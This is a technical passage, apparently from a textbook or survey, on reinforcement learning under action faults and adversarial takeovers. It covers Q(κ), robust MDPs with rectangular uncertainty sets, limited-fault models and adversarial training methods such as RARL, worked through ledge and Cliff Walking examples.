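When P and R are known, Tessler and colleagues solve the model by alternating two steps. First, they fix the adversary's policy and find the agent's best reply by solving an ordinary MDP with any standard method. Then they use the resulting values to update the adversary, which switches in each state to the action with the lowest Q. This update only requires finding a minimum in each state, whereas a general zero-sum game would require solving a small game there, with randomised play on both sides.

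On the ledge with κ = 0.05, suppose the adversary starts by always stepping forward. The agent's best reply is the short route, which is worth −2. The adversary then compares −1 for stepping forward with −101 for stepping off, and switches to stepping off. The short route is now worth −7, so the agent switches to the long one. The adversary has no reason to change again, so the procedure stops.

The agent's computed values approach the true ones from above, because an adversary that is not yet playing its best leaves the agent better off. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. The guarantee still holds if the players swap roles, with the adversary computing a full best reply and the agent making the one-step update.

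In a softer version, the adversary moves only a fraction η of the way to its new policy in each round. Each round then multiplies the error by at most 1 − η + γη. For γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1 this factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9, so the number of rounds guaranteed to reduce the error to a hundredth of its initial value rises from 44 to 459. Tessler and colleagues expect the slower version to be less sensitive to errors in the computed values, because a similar method for single agents is, but they leave the analysis to future work. They also point out that a small change in the adversary's policy can completely change the agent's best reply. On the ledge at κ = 0.05, the agent prefers the short route if the adversary steps off in fewer than 80% of its takeovers and the long route if it steps off in more, so a change from 79% to 81% reverses the agent's choice.

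The soft update also has a form that uses gradients, which is the basis of the neural-network versions.

### Learning with Q(κ)

Policy iteration needs the transition probabilities. An agent that does not have them can learn the same values from experience by changing the target in Q-learning. Klima and colleagues described the general idea in 2018, with algorithms for two cooperating agents, and gave the single-agent versions the following year. Their Q(κ) uses the target

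r + γ [(1 − κ) max_a′ Q(s′, a′) + κ min_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

This is the random-fault target from the previous section, with the minimum in place of the average.

Learning has settled when every Q(s, a) equals the expected value of its target, that is, when

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [(1 − κ) max_a′ Q(s′, a′) + κ min_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

The bracket is the value V(s′) from the takeover model, so this is the equation we derived from the game. It has only one solution when γ is below 1. Q(κ), which starts from a learning rule, therefore arrives at the same values as the policy iteration of Tessler and colleagues, which starts from a game.

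Expected SARSA(κ) replaces the maximum with the average over the policy that the agent is following, exploration included:

r + γ [(1 − κ) Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) + κ min_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

Expected SARSA(κ) is more cautious than Q(κ) because it also accounts for the agent's own random actions. On the ledge with ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.02, Q(κ) values the short route at −4 and selects it, while Expected SARSA(κ) values that route at −8.9 and selects the long one. As with ordinary SARSA, this caution is useful only while the agent is still exploring.

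Mixing optimism and pessimism in the target predates Q(κ). Klima and colleagues describe Q(κ) as comparable to the β-pessimistic Q-learning that Gaskett proposed in 2003, and as one example of their more general method, in which any set of policies may take control. García and Fernández (2015) mention Gaskett's work among methods that take the worst outcome into account in their survey of safe reinforcement learning. *Balanced Q-learning* (2021) also mixes the maximum and the minimum, but it does so to control Q-learning's tendency to overestimate action values, adjusting the weight on the minimum during learning. The weight is not a fault probability, because nobody takes over the agent's actions in that setting.

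### Why the learning converges

Klima and colleagues use Szepesvári and Littman's theory of generalized MDPs to prove convergence. A generalized MDP keeps the structure of the Bellman equation but allows other operations to replace the maximum over actions and the average over next states. The main requirement is that these operations are non-expansions, meaning that they never enlarge the difference between two inputs.

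To see that this holds for Q(κ), take two tables of action values whose entries differ by at most d. The action with the highest value in the first table has a value at most d lower in the second, so the second table's maximum is at most d below the first's. The same argument works with the tables swapped, so the two maxima differ by at most d, and so do the two minima. The weighted averages of maximum and minimum therefore differ by at most (1 − κ)d + κd = d.

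Averaging over next states does not enlarge the difference either, and the reward is the same for both tables. The discount factor then reduces the difference to at most γd. Each application of the equation therefore brings any two tables closer together, so only one table can solve the equation, and applying the equation repeatedly converges to that table from any starting point.

Klima and colleagues state that any linear combination of non-expansions is a non-expansion. This is too broad, since twice the maximum is a linear combination but can double the distance between two inputs. The error doesn't affect their proof, because the weights 1 − κ and κ are never negative and sum to 1.

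A learner sees only sampled next states, so it also needs bounded rewards and step sizes that shrink quickly enough for the noise to average out but slowly enough to correct any initial error. It must also keep trying every action in every state. Under these conditions, Q(κ) converges with probability 1 for any fixed κ. If κ falls to zero during training, Q(κ) converges to the ordinary optimal values.

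The proof covers Expected SARSA(κ) when ε is fixed, because the algorithm's target is then a weighted average of the maximum, the minimum and the mean. Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ) converge to different values, although Klima and colleagues use the same symbol for both limits. At κ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the ledge's value is −6 under Q(κ) and −10.75 under Expected SARSA(κ). Klima and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that Expected SARSA(κ) also converges when exploration gradually stops.

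### Preparing for attacks that never happen in training

Q(κ) can learn to avoid the ledge without experiencing a takeover. The agent and the adversary have the same actions, so when the agent learns the value of an action, it also learns what an adversary could do by taking it. If the agent steps off the ledge once while exploring and records a value of −101, then each time it later reaches the ledge, the target for the move that brought it there is −1 + 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−101) = −7. An ordinary Q-learner with the same experience would use −2.

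The agent still has to learn what stepping off does. Until it has tried the action, the minimum in its target uses only the initial value in its table for that action, so training can involve accidents even without attacks. Training in simulation is one way to avoid real accidents, and Klima and colleagues note that their method can learn from a model of the environment.

Sharing one set of actions also greatly reduces the number of values to learn. Littman's minimax Q-learning stores a value for every combination of the two players' actions, which makes sixteen entries per state when each player has four actions, and the learner has to observe the opponent's action. Q(κ) needs only four entries per state. Klima and colleagues acknowledge that losing control can be treated as a new Markov game, but argue that a general learning method applied to that game would not exploit the fact that both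 players have the same actions.

In return, the designer has to supply what the agent cannot learn from attack-free data, including the adversary's aim and κ, or at least an estimate of it. Taking the minimum over the agent's own table assumes that the adversary wants exactly the opposite of what the agent wants and knows the agent's values well enough to act on this. If the adversary has another aim, Klima and colleagues propose learning a second table for it from the same experience, weighting each update by how likely the adversary would have been to choose the action, compared with the agent. The agent's own table also has no entries for actions that only the adversary can take, such as switching off a brake that the agent cannot reach.

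If takeovers occur during training, the learner has to record the executed action, because recording the intended action would count the takeovers twice, once in the data and again in the target. On the ledge at κ = 0.03, the data would lower the value of stepping forward from −1 to −4, and the target would then lower the value of the ledge to 0.97 × (−4) + 0.03 × (−101) = −6.91. The agent would take the long route, although the short one is really worth −5.

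Training neural networks without attacks may not be enough. Tessler and colleagues found that their takeover method improved performance only when the adversary also acted during training.

### Cliff Walking under attack

Klima and colleagues also ran Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ) on the three versions of Cliff Walking from the previous section: no faults, 10% random replacement and 10% attack. The attacker chose the action with the lowest Q-value, and both algorithms used κ = 0.1 in every version.

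An attacker makes the edge of the cliff much more dangerous than random faults do. An attacker who replaces 10% of the commands causes a fall on 10% of the steps along the edge. Over ten steps, the chance of a fall is about 65%, compared with 22% for random replacement at the same rate. If the agent stays one row away from the edge, the attacker needs two consecutive takeovers, which happen on only about 1% of the steps. Moving away from the cliff is a very effective defence because the takeovers are independent. It would help less if the attacker could keep control for several steps.

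Klima and colleagues measured average return over the first 100 episodes (300 trials) and over 100,000 episodes (10 trials). Over the first 100 episodes, Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ) did better than the other algorithms in all three versions, and their advantage was clearest under attack. Over 100,000 episodes, they did better than Q-learning and SARSA and at least as well as Expected SARSA.

Preparing for attacks helped even in the version without faults, because the agents were still exploring while their returns were measured. Near a cliff, a random exploratory move can do the same harm as a fault. An agent that overestimates the danger of attack stays farther from the edge, so it loses less return to its own random moves. This result does not show that Q(κ) would still have an advantage without exploration or attacks.

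The results under attack are also hard to interpret. The paper does not specify whether the learners recorded their intended or executed actions, which determines whether ordinary Q-learning could have learned about the attacks. If the attacker chose the action with the lowest value in each learner's own table, as the definition suggests, the algorithms did not all face the same attacker, especially early in training when the tables were inaccurate.

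A second experiment tests more directly how well the algorithms prepare for unseen attacks. Each algorithm trained for 100,000 episodes without faults, then ran for 50,000 test episodes in which attacks occurred with a probability between 0.001 and 0.2 per state. The new algorithms were given this probability in advance as κ. They generally compared well with the others, but SARSA or Expected SARSA did about equally well in parts of the range. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the small number of safe and reasonably short paths in Cliff Walking, which limits how much one cautious algorithm can outperform another.

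Two facts support this explanation. First, the start in the textbook layout is right next to the cliff, so an attack on the first move causes a fall whatever path the agent has planned. At κ = 0.1 this happens 0.11 times per episode on average, which lowers every algorithm's return by about 11 points. Second, SARSA and Expected SARSA had already learned some caution from exploration, because a 2.5% chance of an exploratory fall at each step along the edge is as dangerous as an attacker with κ = 0.025.

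In the last experiment, κ, the assumed attack probability, stayed at 0.1 while the actual probability varied from 0.025 to 0.2. This error did little harm in Cliff Walking, where the new algorithms still did better than Q-learning and about as well as SARSA, whose results varied much more between runs.

The ledge example suggests why. The best route changes only at κ = 0.04, so an agent that assumes 0.1 takes the best route whether the true value is 0.05 or 0.2. An error matters only if the assumed and true values are on different sides of that threshold, and then its direction matters too. If the agent assumes 0.1 and the true value is 0.01, it takes the long route and earns −6 instead of −3. If it assumes 0.01 and the true value is 0.1, it takes the short route and earns −12 instead of −6. Overestimating κ loses at most 4 points here, which is the difference between the two routes when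 nothing goes wrong. The loss from underestimating κ keeps growing with the true value, by one point for every additional percentage point.

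## How these models relate to robust Markov decision processes

In the takeover model, the adversary can only replace one of the agent's actions with another. The adversary in a robust MDP is more general, because it chooses the transition probabilities from a given set. In many applications there is no attacker, and the set represents the designer's uncertainty about these probabilities. For example, a hospital with limited data on how patients respond to treatment may want a policy that works well for every response rate consistent with the data. If we can write a fault model as a robust MDP, we can use existing theorems to determine when the worst case is easy to compute, when the agent should randomise, and whether an adversary gains by changing its behaviour over time.

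### Uncertainty sets and rectangularity

A robust MDP has the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary MDP. Instead of one table of transition probabilities P, it has an uncertainty set U of possible tables. A policy's value is its expected discounted return under the worst table in U, and the agent solves

max_π min_{P ∈ U} (expected discounted return of π under P)

*Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) traces robust MDPs back to Satia and Lave in 1973, but most of the research followed 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

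For an arbitrary set U, even finding the worst table for a single given policy is NP-hard in general, and the best policy may have to remember the past. This is because the adversary's choice in one state may restrict its choices in others, so we cannot use the Bellman equation, which works out the worst case one state at a time.

Rectangular sets avoid this difficulty. In an s-rectangular set, each state s has its own set U_s of possible transition probabilities, and every combination of choices across states is allowed. The worst case then satisfies

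V(s) = max_π min_{P ∈ U_s} Σ_a π(a) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

An (s,a)-rectangular set goes further and has a separate set U_sa for each action in each state. The minimum can then be taken for each action separately:

V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ U_sa} [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′)]

Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, proved that an (s,a)-rectangular problem has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Wiesemann and co-authors showed in 2013 that for s-rectangular sets, an optimal policy that depends only on the current state may have to randomise. Their result requires the set to be closed and convex, where convex means that it contains every mixture of its members.

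Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows why randomising can help. From a start state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the other action reverses these probabilities. Leaving the good state earns 1, leaving the bad state earns nothing, and both lead back to the start. The adversary picks p from 0 to 1. An agent that always takes the same action earns nothing, because the adversary can choose the p that always sends it to the bad state. An agent that tosses a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. With γ = 0.9, its expected discounted return is 0.5 × 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.37.

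This set is s-rectangular because a single p determines the effects of both actions. In the (s,a)-rectangular version, the adversary picks a separate p for each action and can make both lead to the bad state. The agent then earns nothing, even if it randomises.

### Who moves first

The two kinds of rectangularity correspond to two orders of moves in a zero-sum game. Grand-Clément turns an (s,a)-rectangular problem into a game in which the players take turns. In state s the agent picks an action a, which moves the game to an intermediate position (s, a). The adversary then picks a distribution from U_sa, and the next state is drawn from it. Each step of the original problem takes two turns, so the discount factor per turn is √γ. The adversary sees the agent's action before moving, so the agent gains nothing by randomising.

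A convex s-rectangular problem corresponds to a game with simultaneous moves. The adversary chooses transition probabilities for all actions in the current state without knowing which action the agent has drawn. The agent may then have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors. In both games, rectangularity means that a player's choice in one state does not limit its choices in another.

Games and robust MDPs also differ in what the players know. In a stochastic game, each player sees the other's past moves and can respond to them. In the usual robust MDP, the adversary picks one table of transition probabilities before play begins, and the agent sees only its own actions and the states it reaches. With discounted rewards, this difference does not affect the value for (s,a)-rectangular sets or convex s-rectangular ones, because both players have optimal strategies that do not depend on earlier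 play. The match therefore meets Garrido-Merchán's standard for an exact reduction, which must preserve both values and solutions.

The difference does matter if the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that an s-rectangular problem may then have no optimal policy, and that when one exists it may need to depend on more than the current state. The takeover model discounts future rewards, so it avoids these problems.

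### Adversaries that change their choice over time

A fault in a robust MDP can be fixed, like a worn motor that behaves the same way for months, or it can change, like an intruder who switches tactics at every step. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, for convex s-rectangular uncertainty sets and discounted rewards, an adversary that can change the transition probabilities at every step and respond to the past does no better than one that picks a single table of transition probabilities and keeps it.

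The example with p shows why convexity matters. If the adversary can pick any p between 0 and 1, it can fix p at one half. The agent then learns nothing useful from experience, and the value is 2.37 whether or not p can change. Suppose instead that p must be either 0 or 1. If the adversary has to keep its choice, the agent discovers it on the first attempt and reaches the good state every time afterwards, so the value is 0.45 + 3.84 = 4.29. If the adversary can choose again on every visit to the start, past observations do not help the agent, and the value drops by 1.92 to 2.37.

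For sets that are not rectangular, an adversary may gain by changing its choice over time, even when the set is convex. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, x and y, and an agent with only one action. The agent starts in x and earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One table sends it to x from both states, another sends it to y from both, and the adversary can choose either table or any mixture. By alternating between the tables, the adversary moves the agent to the other state at every step, so the agent earns nothing. If the adversary must keep one mixture and γ = 0.9, its best choice sends the agent to x about 47% of the time, and the agent's expected discounted reward is about 4.99.

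The set is not rectangular because the adversary cannot send the agent from x to y and from y to x with the same table. An adversary that can change tables between steps avoids this restriction. Grand-Clément proves that an adversary that sees the current state before each choice is effectively choosing from the s-rectangular version of its set, where it can freely combine its options for different states. If it also sees the action, it is effectively choosing from the (s,a)-rectangular version. The set that describes an unchanging fault may therefore be too small to describe an intruder who chooses from the same options at each step.

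An adversary may also have to choose before it sees the current state, like an attacker who reconfigures a whole machine without knowing what it is doing. This makes no difference for rectangular sets, because the adversary can prepare a separate choice for each state. For other sets, the agent's best policy may depend on the time step as well as the state. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a policy that randomises differently on the first step than on later steps guarantees 5/16, while the best policy that depends only on the state guarantees 3/10. The agent should use different probabilities on the first step because the adversary is uncertain about the state only then.

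### The takeover model as a robust MDP

Tessler and colleagues show that the takeover model is a special case of a robust MDP. If the adversary names action b in state s, an agent that intends a faces the averaged transition probabilities of the takeover game,

(1 − κ) P(s′ | s, a) + κ P(s′ | s, b)

and a reward averaged in the same way. Letting the adversary name any b, or any mixture of actions, separately in each state gives a convex uncertainty set that covers both transitions and rewards.

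The same b must determine both the transition and the reward. The formula in the paper minimizes over a set of transitions and a set of rewards separately, which, taken literally, makes the adversary too strong. Suppose one replacement action lowers the agent's immediate reward by 10 and has no later effect, while another leaves the immediate reward unchanged but leads to a state worth 10 less. Ignoring discounting, each lowers the agent's return by 10. An adversary that could combine the reward of the first with the transition of the second would lower it by 20, although no single action does that.

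With rewards and transitions linked in this way, the set is s-rectangular, because the adversary names one b per state whatever the agent intends. In the (s,a)-rectangular version it may name a different b for each intended action, as if it had seen the action first. Let Q(s, a) again be the value of actually executing a. In the s-rectangular version, a policy π is worth

min_b Σ_a π(a) [(1 − κ) Q(s, a) + κ Q(s, b)] = (1 − κ) Σ_a π(a) Q(s, a) + κ min_b Q(s, b)

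In the (s,a)-rectangular version, the minimum moves inside the sum:

Σ_a π(a) [(1 − κ) Q(s, a) + κ min_b Q(s, b)]

The probabilities π(a) sum to 1, so the two expressions are equal. Every policy therefore has the same worst-case value under both kinds of rectangularity, and maximizing over policies gives the takeover equation from the previous section. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives the same equation for tasks with a fixed number of steps by working backwards from the last step. The theorems on changing adversaries also apply, so the adversary gains nothing by varying its replacements or remembering the past.

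The (s,a)-rectangular version also describes faults without an adversary. Suppose a designer knows that commands fail with probability κ but not what replaces them. The possible execution tables E(ã | s, a) are those that execute the intended action with probability 1 − κ and distribute the remaining κ in any way. Averaging the transitions and rewards under each table gives exactly the (s,a)-rectangular takeover set. Planning for an adversary is therefore the same as planning for the worst replacement rule when only the fault probability is known. On the ledge, an agent planning this way should switch to the long route at κ = 0.04, compared with 0.08 when it knows that a coin toss chooses the replacement.

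The fault probability κ may also be uncertain. If the designer knows only that κ lies between 0.01 and 0.05, a robust agent plans for the upper bound, 0.05, which is always the worst case because (1 − κ) max_a Q(s, a) + κ min_b Q(s, b) never increases with κ.

Grand-Clément describes a larger class of uncertainty sets, in which each transition is a mixture of distributions with known weights, though the distributions themselves may be unknown. If the rewards do not depend on the next state, every policy has the same worst-case value under such a set as under its (s,a)-rectangular version. The takeover transitions have this form, with weights 1 − κ and κ. The result holds even if one unknown distribution applies in many states, as when a failing guidance system sends a vehicle to a random destination drawn from the same distribution wherever the vehicle is. The adversary's best choice is the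 same in every state because it always wants that destination to be as bad as possible.

The result does not hold if a fault always executes the same unknown action. Suppose a path crosses two ledges. The first has a drop on the left and a wall on the right, and the second has the reverse. On each ledge, the steering has a 5% chance of failing and pulling the agent to one side, which is always the same but unknown to the designer. The agent can therefore fall from only one of the ledges, and its chance of falling is 5%. A rectangular model lets the fault pull left on the first ledge and right on the second, which gives a 9.75% chance of a fall. That is correct if an intruder chooses the side on each ledge, but it is almost twice the true risk if the fault is a broken part that always pulls the same way.

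### When the executed action is a blend

In the perturbation model of Tessler and colleagues, the executed action is always (1 − α)a + αb, where a is the agent's action and b the adversary's. This requires actions that can be mixed, such as forces or steering angles. Tessler and colleagues compare perturbations to a constant interfering force, such as the effect of a robot being heavier than expected. If acceleration is force divided by mass, then α = 0.2 and b = 0 leave 80% of the intended force, as if the robot were 25% heavier. With the same α and b = −a, 60% of the force remains, as if the robot were 67% heavier. But the model is more pessimistic than one where the robot's mass is unknown but fixed, because the adversary can choose a different b in each state.

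The order of moves matters in this model. Suppose an agent must steer around an obstacle directly ahead. Its actions range from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), and the agent succeeds with probability |x| if the executed action is x. Let α = 0.2. If the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1, so the executed action is 0.8(1) + 0.2(−1) = 0.6 and the agent succeeds with probability 0.6. No other deterministic policy does better.

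Now let the agent choose 1 or −1 with equal probability, and suppose the adversary does not see the draw. For any b, the executed action is 0.8 + 0.2b half the time and −0.8 + 0.2b otherwise. The average of |x| is

½(0.8 + 0.2b) + ½(0.8 − 0.2b) = 0.8

A push to the right helps a right turn as much as it hurts a left turn. The agent cannot secure more than 0.8, because the adversary can always choose b = 0. If the adversary sees the draw before it pushes, it always pushes against the turn, and the agent can again secure only 0.6.

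As a robust MDP, this problem has value 0.8 under s-rectangularity and 0.6 under (s,a)-rectangularity. For α up to one half, the general values are 1 − α and 1 − 2α, so the agent's value falls by α when the adversary sees the draw. In the takeover model with κ = 0.2, the adversary executes 0 whenever it has control. The agent can always choose 1 and succeed with probability 0.8, whether or not the adversary sees its choice.

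Whether randomising helps in the perturbation model depends on how the value Q(s, x) varies with the executed action x. In the obstacle example, Q is convex in x, with its lowest point in the middle, so the agent does best by going far to one side and keeping the choice of side unpredictable. If the agent is trying to stay in the middle of a lane, Q is typically concave, with its highest point in the middle. When Q is concave, replacing a random action with its average never lowers the agent's expected value, whatever b is. The agent then has a deterministic best action, and an adversary that sees it learns nothing new. If Q is linear in x, the value of a blend equals (1 − α)Q(s, a) + αQ(s, b), so the perturbation model has the same value equation as a takeover model with κ = α.

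### Why a ball around the transitions is a different model

Takeover models are a special case of robust MDPs. The uncertainty set of a robust MDP often contains all transition probabilities within some distance of an estimate. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A takeover replaces P(· | s, a) by (1 − κ)P(· | s, a) + κP(· | s, b), which moves it by κ times the total-variation distance between P(· | s, a) and P(· | s, b). That distance is at most 1, so the takeover transitions lie within a ball of radius κ around the original ones. Liu and colleagues similarly observe that the distribution of executed actions lies within κ of the agent's policy.

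The ball usually contains much more than the takeover set. A takeover can only produce transitions that some action in that state already produces, while the ball also allows transitions to states that no action can reach. This can reverse the agent's best choice. In the ledge example, treat the fall as a state that costs 100 on entry, and put a ball of radius 0.05 around every transition on both routes. The worst table now gives each move a 5% chance of a fall, even on the long route, where no action leads to one. With n moves left, the value satisfies

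V_n = −1 + 0.95 V_{n−1} + 0.05 × (−100), with V_0 = 0

This gives V_2 = −11.7 for the short route and V_6 = −31.8 for the long one, so the agent should take the short route. In the takeover model with κ = 0.05, the short route is worth −7 and the long one −6, so the agent should take the long route.

Shrinking the ball does not solve this, because the model still spreads the danger of the ledge over all the moves. At any smaller radius, each additional move adds a chance of a fall, so the short route remains better.

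The ball also gives the adversary more control over random outcomes. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth −10, and the worst replacement always leads to the state worth −10. With κ = 0.05 and no other rewards or discounting, the takeover value is 0.95 × (−5) + 0.05 × (−10) = −5.25. In a ball of radius 0.05, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad state from 0.5 to 0.55, which gives −5.5. Takeovers do less harm because they occur independently of the action's random outcome, so half of them happen when the agent would have reached the bad state anyway.

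The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Grand-Clément and colleagues list among the usual ways to build such sets, leads to a different mistake. A distribution's divergence from the estimate is infinite if it gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the estimate. On the ledge, all moves are deterministic when commands work, so a set of any finite radius contains only the original transitions. The short route keeps its value of −2, and the agent ignores the fault.

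A designer can use a different radius for each state and action. With a radius of 0.05 for stepping forward from the ledge and zero everywhere else, the short route is worth −7 and the long route −6, as in the takeover model. But the designer has to specify where the danger is, while in the takeover model this follows from the available actions. Tessler and colleagues study faulty actions partly because it is often unclear how to choose an uncertainty set for the transitions, and in their models a single number determines that set.

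The larger ball is appropriate if the danger does not come from the commands. If gusts of wind can blow the agent off either route with probability 0.05 per move, then −11.7 and −31.8 are the correct values, and the takeover model overestimates the value of the long route. Adding a "blown off" action for the adversary alone would let the takeover model represent the gusts, but the adversary and the agent would then have different action sets.

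### Faults that are limited in number

The takeover model allows any number of faults, although a long series is unlikely. An engineer may instead want to guarantee good behaviour as long as at most k faults occur. Mannor and co-authors introduced a model of this kind in 2012, called "lightning does not strike twice". In the version that Grand-Clément describes, faults have no assigned probability, and the adversary chooses when to depart from the normal transition probabilities, up to k times during a run.

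Such a limit is not rectangular, because a fault in one state leaves fewer for the others. A rectangular set would let the adversary use its only fault in every state and on every visit. As with the repeated commands and lasting outages of earlier sections, the solution is to enlarge the state, in this case by the number j of faults remaining. For faults that replace the agent's action with another action b, the value equation becomes

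V(s, j) = max_a min { R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, j), min_b [R(s, b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, b) V(s′, j − 1)] }

With j faults left, the adversary either lets the action through and keeps all j, or replaces the action and has j − 1 left. When j = 0, the ordinary Bellman equation applies. Including j in the state makes the problem rectangular again, with k + 1 copies of each state.

On the ledge, a single available fault gives the short route a value of −102, because the adversary will certainly use it there. The agent should take the long route, as it would in a takeover model with κ above 0.04. The two models' results differ more when the agent makes many trips. Suppose it makes N deliveries, a fall gives a reward of −100 but ends only the current delivery, and the adversary has one fault for the whole series. If the agent always takes the long route, its total reward is −6N and the adversary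 never uses its fault. If it always takes the short route and the adversary pushes it off on the first trip, it receives −102 for that delivery and −2 for each of the others, for a total of −100 − 2N.

This is less than 6N when N is above 25. With 100 deliveries, the agent should start with the short route and accept the risk of a fall, because its total cost is then at most 300 instead of 600. The adversary cannot do better by waiting. If it lets the first 75 deliveries through, the agent has accumulated a cost of 150 and can take the long route for the last 25, which adds another 150 for a total of 300. Once the adversary has used its fault, the agent can safely take the short route. With independent takeovers at a constant κ, the best route would be the same on every trip, since past faults would not change the probability of future ones.

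This strategy requires the agent to know how many faults have occurred. Grand-Clément stresses that this is a strong assumption, because ordinary robust MDPs let the agent observe only states and its own actions. In the delivery example, a fall reveals the fault. But an agent that sees only the next state cannot tell a fault from bad luck if its intended action could also have led to that state. The assumption is more reasonable for execution faults when the equipment reports which action it executed.

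Grand-Clément also covers k-rectangularity, a generalisation for problems with a fixed number of steps in which no state occurs twice. It applies when the adversary's past choices can leave at most k different sets of options for the remaining states. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, since past choices never matter, and a limit of K faults gives k = K + 1. The steering fault that always pulls to the same unknown side gives k = 3, because the remaining options can be left only, right only, or either. The enlarged state space has at most k times as many states as the original.

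The agent must again see the adversary's past choices. In the steering example, it would have to learn which way the steering would have pulled even on steps where nothing went wrong. Some simple-looking sets also need a very large k. For example, if the fault has m possible modes and past observations can rule out any combination of them, up to 2^m − 1 sets of modes can remain. Grand-Clément adds that it is unclear how to extend the method to problems without a fixed end.

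### Random slips in an adversarial environment

In the takeover model, an adversary replaces actions and the environment responds at random. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) includes the reverse case, in which the agent sometimes takes an unintended action at random and the environment responds adversarially. "Trembling hand" is the game-theory term for a player's tendency to occasionally make a move by mistake.

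Yu and colleagues give their agents goals that concern the whole course of events and not just the final state, such as putting up both pillars of an arch before placing the top block. They write these goals in a logic called LTLf. An automaton, a machine with finitely many states, reads the events and tracks whether the agent has met the goal. The agent maximizes the probability of meeting the goal, and the original state combined with the automaton's state gives it all the information it needs to do so.

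The probability of each slip depends on the state and the intended action, so the slips form a table E(ã | s, a). If the environment is deterministic, the problem is an ordinary MDP, as it was for random faults. In an adversarial environment, each executed action ã instead has a set F(s, ã) of possible next states, and the environment picks one of them. If V(s) is the highest probability of success that the agent can guarantee, then

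V(s) = max_a Σ_ã E(ã | s, a) min_{s′ ∈ F(s, ã)} V(s′)

The agent averages over its own execution errors and assumes the worst response to each. Yu and colleagues call this model an MDP with set-valued transitions and solve it by value iteration. This type of robust MDP is particularly easy to solve because the adversary chooses from a list of states rather than a set of probability distributions. The worst response to an executed action is the same whatever the agent intended, so, as in the takeover model, the adversary gains nothing by knowing the intended action.

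In an example slip table from Yu and colleagues, the agent executes its intended action with probability 0.9 and two other actions with probabilities 0.04 and 0.06. Suppose the environment can set the agent's probability of success to 1 or 0.8 after the intended action and to 0.5 or 0.3 after the first slip, and the agent always fails after the second. The agent can then guarantee a success probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.732. A model that treats the environment's options as equally likely gives 0.826, which overstates the guarantee. If an adversary also chose which slip occurs, it would always choose the second, and the guarantee would fall to 0.72.

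The agent can sometimes avoid slips altogether. In Yu and colleagues' main example, a robot building an arch may pick up the wrong block or put a block in the wrong place. Doing nothing is the only action it always executes correctly, although an adversarial environment can still respond to it.

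## Training an agent against an adversary over its actions

Q(κ) stores one value for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot whose joint angles and motor forces vary continuously. Neural networks can represent values and policies for such a robot, but the agent can no longer look up the most damaging action in a table. One solution is to train a second network to find it.

### An adversary with forces of its own

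In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) aim to train robots in simulation to cope with real masses and friction, which differ from the simulated ones. They observe that such an error acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the effect is like something pushing back against the robot's feet. Their method, RARL, therefore trains the agent together with an adversary that pushes the simulated robot at chosen points and receives the negative of the agent's reward.

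In this zero-sum Markov game, the adversary applies an extra force to the robot rather than replacing the agent's action, which the motors execute as intended. The adversary acts at every step, so there is no fault probability, and the designer limits the strength of its forces instead. Pinto and colleagues mention that both players could instead share the same actions, like a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. They prefer separate actions because the designer can then aim the adversary at the robot's weak points, or let it do things the agent cannot, such as suddenly changing the friction. But with separate actions, the agent's action values no longer measure the effects of the adversary's actions, so the adversary has to learn these from its own experience. The effect of a push also depends on what the agent is doing, so the agent may have to randomise its actions.

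Training alternates between the players. The agent improves its policy with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy, while the adversary's policy stays fixed. Then the adversary improves its policy in the same way while the agent's stays fixed. The adversary has to keep learning because the agent could otherwise specialise in beating one opponent. Unlike Littman's minimax Q-learning, this procedure doesn't require solving a small game in every state, but it has no proof of convergence.

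Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart (InvertedPendulum) and moving a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah". For each task, they trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone, from different random starting points. The RARL policies generally did better when a newly trained adversary attacked them and when masses or friction changed. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary learned to push in the direction of motion, so the cart had to go even faster to stay under the pole. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

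Choosing the adversary's strength is difficult. Pinto and colleagues warn that large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the agent from completing the task. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), RARL's adversary can also learn faster than the agent, which leads to excessive disturbances. The paper proposes scoring the agent by its accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared size of the disturbances, so a large disturbance counts for less than a small one that adds the same cost.

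*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) replaces RARL's single adversary with a group and updates only the most damaging few. In its experiments, training against a single adversary protected the agent fairly well from simple action noise, but training against the group protected it better from an adversary trained to attack the finished policy. Updating the whole group each time worked poorly, even against the most damaging adversary in that group.

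### Action-robust DDPG

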